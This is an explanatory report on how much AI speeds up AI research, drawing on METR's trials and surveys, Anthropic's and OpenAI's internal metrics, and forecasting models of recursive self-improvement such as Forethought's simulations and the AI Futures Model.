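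Most studies measure the speed-up on one kind of task, which is larger than the speed-up for research as a whole. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, 4 of them spent programming. If AI makes programming four times as fast, those 4 weeks shrink to 1 and the project takes 9 weeks, which is only 1.33 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would be only 1.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

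The amount of code written is a worse guide, because a project that needs 1,000 lines doesn't finish sooner if AI writes 4,000. The share of work that AI carries out can also be misleading. An agent might do 90% of the tasks and save no time if people spend as long checking its work as they used to spend doing the tasks themselves.

A perfect measure of the speed-up would not be enough to estimate ε_RC, which describes how research output changes as the index rises. Suppose two laboratories each get twice as much research done as they would without AI. If that took a 5-point gain on the index at the first laboratory and a 20-point gain at the second, each point added about 15% at the first and 3.5% at the second, compounded.

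### Randomised trials

The best-designed study is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which METR ran partly to learn when AI might speed up AI research enough to create a feedback loop. Programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

*IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, summarizes a study in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They had worked on the projects involved for five years on average, so they may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers would.

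METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It cut the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Some developers also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

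The missing tasks could change the estimate a lot. Suppose the tasks developers held back from the trial would fill a fifth of their time without AI, and that AI cuts the time for these by 90% and the time for the rest by 4%. Developers would then work 1.27 times as fast overall, but the speedup measured in the trial would be only 1.04 times.

The data METR collected also suggest that including the held-back tasks would have raised the estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The estimate was 25% for the developer who gained most.

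The two trials give a very rough estimate of the change per index point. The original developers took 19% longer with AI in the first trial and 18% less time in the second, so the effect of AI on their speed improved by a factor of 1.19/0.82, or 1.45. The frontier of the index rose by about 8 points between the trials, which implies an improvement of about 5% per point. The intervals are wide enough to be consistent with no improvement, and only some of the original developers returned for the second trial. The estimate also covers only programming, so the gain for research as a whole would be smaller.

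### Records from software companies

Company records cover far more people than the trials do, but they have no randomly chosen comparison group. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the software analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Some of the extra code therefore created work for other people, and measures of individual output don't count that work.

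The same review reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, according to its chief executive, and that engineers approve it. How much time this saves depends on how much of their time engineers previously spent writing code. If writing code took a fifth of their week and AI eliminated three-quarters of that work, they would save 15% of their time and work 1.18 times as fast.

### METR's survey

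METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The survey used three versions of a question about how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times.

METR expected this gap, because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the project. METR considers the value of the work the better guide to research progress, although people find it harder to judge.

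Respondents may still have overestimated the value. They estimated AI's contribution in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which ran from February to June that year, found a slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because the trial involved different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

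The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on employees' views of their own work.

Respondents' median estimate rose from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026, while the frontier of the index rose by about 14 points, which gives an increase of about 3% per point. An error that inflated both answers by the same factor would not affect this rate, but many respondents probably remembered the earlier year poorly.

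### The laboratories' own measures

AI companies have the most relevant data, because their staff do the research in question. Their figures have risen quickly:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
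| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

The first two estimates come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

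Some of Anthropic's other examples show why output can rise faster than progress. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so AI did not save the company four years of work. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

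METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, says it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like these. It also argues that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the research.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

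The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. It then used Claude to investigate how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model to rate how automated it was.

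Converting the 26% into a speed-up requires further assumptions. If the index weighted tasks by the time people once spent on them, and AI-led tasks now took no human time, the work would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If supervising the AI-led tasks took a fifth of their original time, this would fall to 1.26. AI help with the other tasks would raise both figures. But a task list drawn from July 2026 probably includes work that staff took on only because AI had made it easy, and AI is especially likely to lead such work.

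OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figure of 3.1 agent workdays is the agents' running time divided into 8-hour days, so an hour spent on an idea that fails counts as much as an hour that leads to an improvement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the number measures work handed to agents, not researchers replaced.

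OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. An AI classifier judges whether agents did what researchers asked, excluding sessions with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny share of agents' work.

In October, AI succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% time horizon of no more than about three hours. This supports Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, that AI's time horizon is much shorter on real research than on METR's tests. But the success rate had doubled since March, so a short horizon is compatible with rapid improvement.

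The closest measure of the total effect is how fast a company's models improve. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, because METR's range includes values below 2.

Research effort could also have quadrupled without progress doubling in speed. With λ at 0.4, as in the earlier examples, four times the effort produces only 1.74 times as many improvements.

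Both companies sell the systems whose usefulness they are measuring, and impressive figures help them attract customers and investors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may publish strong results on research tests and leave out weak ones. It adds that they also have a motive to withhold strong results, because evidence that AI outperforms people at research could alarm the public. Outside checks would help, and Anthropic reportedly plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

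### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to check whether progress is already self-sustaining. Their threshold for this is about 15% more research effort per index point. They calculate it as 1/(1 × 6.5), where r is 1 and 6.5 is the number of index points per log point of algorithmic efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

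Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. They set the starting productivity multiple at 1 because studies at the time did not clearly show any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. They conclude that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

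That conclusion depends on r. The table uses the estimate for computer chess, the value that Cunningham and colleagues chose, and the estimate for language models based on papers:

| Returns to research (r) | Threshold per index point | Loop gain with a fourfold uplift | Uplift over 16 points needed for a loop gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 18.5% | 0.47 | 19-fold |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.56 | 12-fold |
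| 1.89 | 8.1% | 1.06 | 3.7-fold |

Setting r to 1.89 narrowly reverses the conclusion. An uplift of 3.5 instead of 4 would reverse it again, and Anthropic expects that the true uplift was below 4.

The inputs also come from different people and different measures. The starting point relies on studies such as METR's trial, which timed open-source developers, while the fourfold figure is Anthropic staff's estimate of their own uplift. That estimate was for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models differ by 2 points on the index, the estimate becomes about 8% or 10% per point, depending on which scores higher. The r of 1.89 is based on the number of papers as a measure of research effort, whereas the uplift is in how much staff produce, so multiplying the two mixes two definitions of effort.

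A larger problem is that the staff's estimate covers only their own output, which is one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues accept that total research rises by less than staff output. Suppose labour has a weight of one-third, experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1. Fourfold labour then raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.59. That is about 3% per index point, which gives a loop gain of only 0.19 if r is 1 and 0.35 if r is 1.89.

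Staff also used far more inference compute than in early 2025, but ε_RC should be estimated with inference compute held fixed. Part of the fourfold uplift therefore came from running more agents rather than from better agents, and correcting for this would lower the estimate further.

One error goes the other way. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so it understates the recent gain per point if that gain has been rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9%, but each point would have added about 6% at first and 19% at the end, which is above the 15% threshold. A survey repeated with every new model would show such a change, which a single comparison with early 2025 can't.

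In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link in the model is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Estimating the effect from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a method that needs no estimate of uplift. If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research. The elasticity of research effort to an input then equals that input's share of spending. If 10% of spending goes on AI labour (inference for research), 1% more AI labour raises research effort by about 0.1%.

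They model AI labour as C^γ × K, where K is inference compute for research and γ describes how much a better system is worth compared with more copies of the old one. This gives

ε_RC = γ × S_K

where S_K is inference's share of research spending. Earlier work on the trade-off between training and inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. One index point is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more inference compute.

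No laboratory has published S_K, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough illustration. Its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. Over 250 working days, these rates come to $150,000 and $600,000 a year. If a researcher costs $1 million a year including equity, and experiments cost another $2 million per researcher, inference's share rises from about 5% to 17%, and ε_RC rises from 0.7–1.4% per index point to 2.5–5%.

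The October range is well below the 15% threshold and includes the 3% implied by METR's survey. But the assumed costs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own inference, which would lower the share. On the other hand, the heaviest users raise the average well above the median, since a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were already using more than $7,000 of tokens a day in August.

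The formula also assumes that laboratories divide their budgets optimally, which is doubtful when usage quadruples in two months. If they underuse agents, S_K will understate what agents contribute. The estimate of γ is also weak because it combines two studies that used different tasks and older models.

### Measures that companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Two of them, compute's share of research spending and how a company divides its compute between activities, would together give S_K. For example, if compute makes up 70% of spending and research inference uses 20% of that compute, S_K is 14%. They consider both metrics relatively easy for companies to calculate. They suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals.

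Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers divide their time. These records would provide the weights for calculations like the 12-week example and show whether researchers spend the time they save on new experiments or on checking AI's work. They also want staff surveys that separate kinds of research, and trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks. They warn that trials from different years may be hard to compare because the participants differ in skill.

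Other metrics are harder to interpret. A falling number of researchers could indicate automation, but so far laboratories have hired quickly even as AI has taken on more of the work. Faster gains in compute efficiency would show that progress had sped up, but not whether AI was the cause.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such metrics lag behind events, and that Chan and colleagues name no level at which automation becomes excessive. The cost-share formula does imply a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With γ at 0.3, inference would have to be about 51% of research spending if r is 1, or 27% if r is 1.89. With γ at 0.15 and r at 1, even a 100% share would not quite be enough.

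## What the model structures imply for forecasts

As long as chip supply, the number of researchers and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their past rates, a forecaster hardly needs to know which of them drives the others, because models that fit the same past data will extrapolate it in the same way. Their forecasts diverge when the growth rate of one input changes, because the models attribute different shares of past progress to that input.

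### A slowdown in compute

Suppose training compute, experimental compute, the number of researchers and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing by 1.1 log points a year, so effective training compute has been growing by 2.2. Now suppose growth in both training and experimental compute halves to 0.55, while the number of researchers keeps growing by 1.1.

If algorithms improve at their own pace whatever happens to compute, A still grows by 1.1, and effective compute grows by

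0.55 + 1.1 = 1.65

Now let research effort depend equally on experimental compute and researchers, with r at 1. After the slowdown,

g_R = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.825
g_A = 1 × 0.825 = 0.825

Effective compute then settles at 0.55 + 0.825 = 1.375.

Finally, add feedback, so that 1% more effective compute raises research effort by 0.25%. AI must then have contributed 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55 log points a year to effort in the past. Total effort grew by 1.65, and r has to be 1.1/1.65, or 0.67, to produce the same history. After the slowdown,

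g_A = 0.67 × [0.825 + 0.25 × (0.55 + g_A)]

Solving for g_A gives 0.77, so effective compute settles at 1.32.

Part of this fall comes from the loop. If AI's contribution to effort had kept growing at 0.55, growth in effective compute would have settled at 1.47. But slower growth in effective compute also slows the growth of AI's contribution, which lowers the figure to 1.32. The loop therefore amplifies slowdowns as well as gains. The table also shows the opposite case, in which compute growth rises by half to 1.65.

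| What drives algorithms | Growth of effective compute if compute growth halves | If compute growth rises by half | Five-year gain after the halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the model | 1.65 | 2.75 | 3,800-fold |
| Researchers and compute | 1.375 | 3.025 | 970-fold |
| Researchers, compute and AI | 1.32 | 3.08 | 740-fold |

Without any change, the five-year gain would have been about 60,000-fold. In this example, the feedback matters less than whether experiments need compute. Letting compute affect research lowers growth by 0.275, and adding the feedback lowers it by another 0.055.

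These are eventual rates, and algorithmic progress may take years to reach them. With λ and β at 0.4 and no feedback, effective compute would still be growing by 1.56 log points a year one year after the slowdown, and by 1.42 after five. A researcher who measured growth after one year could easily conclude, mistakenly, that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute.

### Extending the trend

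Trend extrapolation predicts capability from the date alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues start from the 39-minute time horizon of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. Halving compute growth would not change this date, because compute is not in the calculation. Kwa and colleagues do expect limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat. They also expect substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which is close to the latest horizon estimates.

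The forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. METR (2026) puts the error in measured horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. An error of a factor of two moves the forecast by only one doubling time, but shortening the doubling time to four months cuts the wait from 4.8 years to 2.7. The forecast also depends on the type of task: METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, a gap equal to three to four years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

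*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised data, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. The prediction goes beyond extrapolation because it depends on a view of what caused the recent growth.

### Compute as the only driver

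Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the calendar with compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms follow the Jones law with experimental compute as the only research input. On a balanced growth path, this gives

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where ε is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute. The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so they infer that ε was constant as well. Halving compute growth then halves horizon growth, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. In the worked case above, with r at 1, the same structure takes the growth of effective compute down to 1.1.

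To check ε, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A common slope on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how each developer balanced data and model size. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They don't consider this decisive because the gains seem to flatten for the largest models.

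OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the gains from compute flatten, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

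Longer lead times are an independent reason to expect slower compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

The model is a one-way chain from compute to algorithms to capability, and Whitfill and colleagues say it rules out acceleration through software alone. They also tried adding human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI they assume grow 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked case without feedback, it lowers effective compute growth by 37.5%, because the number of researchers grows as fast as compute did before the halving and researchers have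 half the weight in algorithmic progress.

The claim that algorithms adjust within months is less secure. If algorithms grow by 1.1 log points a year, half of any deviation disappears in under eight months when β is 1, but takes about 19 months when β is 0.4. Recent data also cast doubt on the assumption that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, which means 75% faster growth, so compute growth should have risen by 75% too. Reasoning models are a more likely cause of the speedup, and a forecast based on the 2019–2025 ratio of the two growth rates can't account for a change like that.

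### When investment responds

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model calculates the path of compute instead of fixing it in advance. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) says the model includes rising spending on chips and research into both hardware and software, and lets AI speed up research before automation is complete. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as one of the two foundations of the economic literature on recursive self-improvement. Compute, algorithms and capability can all accelerate together in such a model, so a slowdown has to come from something inside it, such as harder research or less money.

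Epoch AI's *GATE* also treats compute as an outcome. In its first module, investment buys effective compute for training and running AI systems, subject to frictions. The next module converts that compute into automated tasks. Automation raises economic output, which funds more investment. If data centres became more expensive to build, there would be less compute, and therefore less automation, lower output and less investment in the next round.

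*GATE* has no single forecast because users can test their own scenarios in it. An important uncertainty is how much effective compute it takes to automate a given share of tasks. If little is needed, investment soon pays for itself and compute keeps growing quickly. If much more is needed, the economic loop described earlier starts too late to make up for slowing investment.

### Simulations of full automation

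Davidson and Houlden (Forethought, 2025) hold compute constant and model what software alone could do. Their model starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. From then on, labour grows in proportion to software. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental compute, and no pauses for safety checks or legal review.

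Each doubling of software takes

previous doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r_L − 1))

where p is the elasticity of the pace of progress to research labour, and r_L is r multiplied by labour's weight in research. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting greater capability as well as efficiency. They then drew four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
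|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour (r_L) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of pace to labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At the medians, the first doubling takes 11 days, and the next takes about 3% less time. The returns fall by the same amount with each doubling and reach zero at the limit. They drop below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on.

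| Progress gained | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year's worth of progress means the combined progress from compute and software in a recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so three years' worth of progress from software alone requires as much software progress as six years at the recent rate would produce.

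The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, it would have to be at least six times as fast to give three years' worth of progress in one year. About 60% of draws from the assumed range are that high. Ten years' worth would need a speed-up of 20, which 17% of draws reach. These shares are almost the same as the simulation's, even though they leave out the feedback loop. The loop matters more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, only about 21% of draws would give three years' worth in four months, and none would give ten.

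The initial speed-up is largely a matter of judgement. Five researchers gave estimates that imply a software speed-up of 10 when asked for the total, but 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple calculation with the Jones law gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

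The median for r_L also depends on several guesses. Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training makes systems more capable as well as cheaper. They raise the result to 4 to account for post-training, then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 to account for the fixed scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 to account for returns getting worse by 2030. Without the initial doubling, the same steps give about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

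### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, also models the years before full automation. Its forecasters supply the paths for compute and human researchers, and the project notes that growth in both slows over time. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, depends on AI, which takes over a growing share of coding and gets better at choosing experiments. Capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In the August 2026 version, it starts at 161 points and initially rises by 15 points a year.

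The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute it would require. The August update adds two methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight.

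A simplified version shows how the uplift method works. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That means about May 2028. Other values discussed in the update change the answer as follows:

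| Present uplift | Doubling time of extra speed (months) | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Months until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 |

The result depends heavily on the other two inputs and very little on the final uplift. Kokotajlo regards the 1.04 from METR's trial as roughly a lower bound.

The August update also simulates the training of each new leading model, because a better algorithm has no effect until a developer trains a model with it. This makes acceleration after the Automated Coder somewhat slower, and very fast acceleration less likely.

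The forecasts differ most in what they assume about compute:

| Model | Compute | Algorithms | Capability | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Not modelled | Not modelled | Horizon doubles at fixed intervals | Doubling time |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Slower growth from about 2028 | Slow down in proportion | Horizon growth slows in proportion | Past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth |
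| *GATE* | Follows investment, which follows output | Part of effective compute | AI performs more tasks as effective compute grows | Compute needed to automate tasks |
| Forethought | Constant | Sudden speed-up, then a limit | Follows software | Initial speed-up and returns to labour |
| AI Futures Project | Grows, but more slowly later | Speed up as AI takes over research | Index rises faster as algorithms speed up | Doubling time of coding uplift |

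### Guessed inputs

The most common criticism of these simulations is false precision. Sampling guessed inputs 100,000 times gives a smooth probability curve, but the curve is no more reliable than the guesses. Forethought accepts this under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and advises readers to trust at most one significant figure. It argues that the broad conclusion holds in two other versions of the model. One allows time for retraining, which leaves the results almost unchanged. The other models a gradual approach to full automation, which raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%, so that figure is not very stable. Both versions also share most of the original guesses.

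Tadepalli objects to the Jones law because it treats research as a single quantity, and he raises the same objection to the models from Forethought and the AI Futures Project. His own simulation also relies on uncertain ranges, so its 49% is not a probability either.

The three methods of the AI Futures Project give similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo finds this striking because he guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. But the same people chose all the inputs, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. A third, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

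A reader of the update questioned the link between uplift and the milestone, because however much AI speeds up programmers, a company that dismisses them all gets nothing done unless the AI can work without them. The full model partly addresses this by defining the milestone as what AI can do alone and using uplift to estimate when AI will reach it. That estimate still requires a judgment about how hard the last tasks will be.

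### Curves fitted to few points

A trend that bends upwards poses a more serious problem. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and its last doubling took four months. The table compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10% at each doubling, using a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon | Months, constant doubling time | Months, shrinking doubling time |
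|---|---|---|
| One working month | 15 | 12 |
| One working year | 30 | 19 |
| Infinite | Never | 36 |

A difference of three months is hard to detect in current data, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans almost four doublings. Yet the long-run forecasts differ greatly. If the doubling time shrank by 5% with each doubling instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 76 months.

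*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that a system with an infinite horizon can complete tasks of any length that people can, which is not the same as having unlimited ability. If AI ever reaches that point, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, but forecasters can't infer from this how sharply the trend bends now. A forum post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, compared several curves and found that straight lines with a break fitted METR's data better than a smooth upward bend. That favours a one-off change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, over steadily growing feedback.

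The AI Futures Project acknowledges that predictions can vary vastly depending on the assumed bend in the time-horizon trend, and that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It therefore now prefers coding uplift, where the bend matters less.

But the uplift trend has even fewer data points. The estimated doubling time of 3.5 months comes from two surveys of Anthropic staff, which found uplifts of 1.25 and 4. The first is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they are not directly comparable. The forecasters reply that staff who overestimate uplift would distort the trend only if their bias had grown. Kokotajlo lengthened his own estimate to five months in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

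### Expert forecasts and events

Experts can judge the strength of the feedback without a formal model. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Respondents estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Their answers concern the effect of capability on research, separately from when the capability arrives. Forethought gives a probability of about 60% for a similar speed-up, three years' progress in one year, but under the much stronger condition of full automation with no human bottlenecks.

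CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, records disagreement among experts about how likely a rapid acceleration is. Some observers see AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

At the other end, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI-driven research could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measures pretraining by how well a model predicts text. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows the error falling from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

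The improvement sped up sharply in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Although OpenAI forecasts very rapid progress, it does not present the recent acceleration as proof of strong feedback. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Zvi himself doubts it.

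Some of the shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. With a doubling time of 218 days, o1's time horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024 should have grown to about 2.5 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours that month, and even the lower end of its interval is 5 hours, twice the forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that her January prediction for the year's time horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March. She also thought that AI had disproved her prediction about papers in top mathematics journals, but on review found the case more ambiguous.

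Forecasts of automated coding have erred in the other direction. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, and he now thinks his later date was the better forecast. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the replacement model of December 2025 gave May 2031 for automated coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. One of several reasons was a switch to METR's revised horizon data.

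Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for expert-level AI have not moved closer together either. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out, Lifland called it "somewhat concerning".

The AI Futures Project also compares *AI 2027* with events, and estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That estimate depends on which measures it includes. One is public attention to AI, which the scenario got most wrong, but the project accepts that this measure is weak evidence of the speed of AI progress. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.
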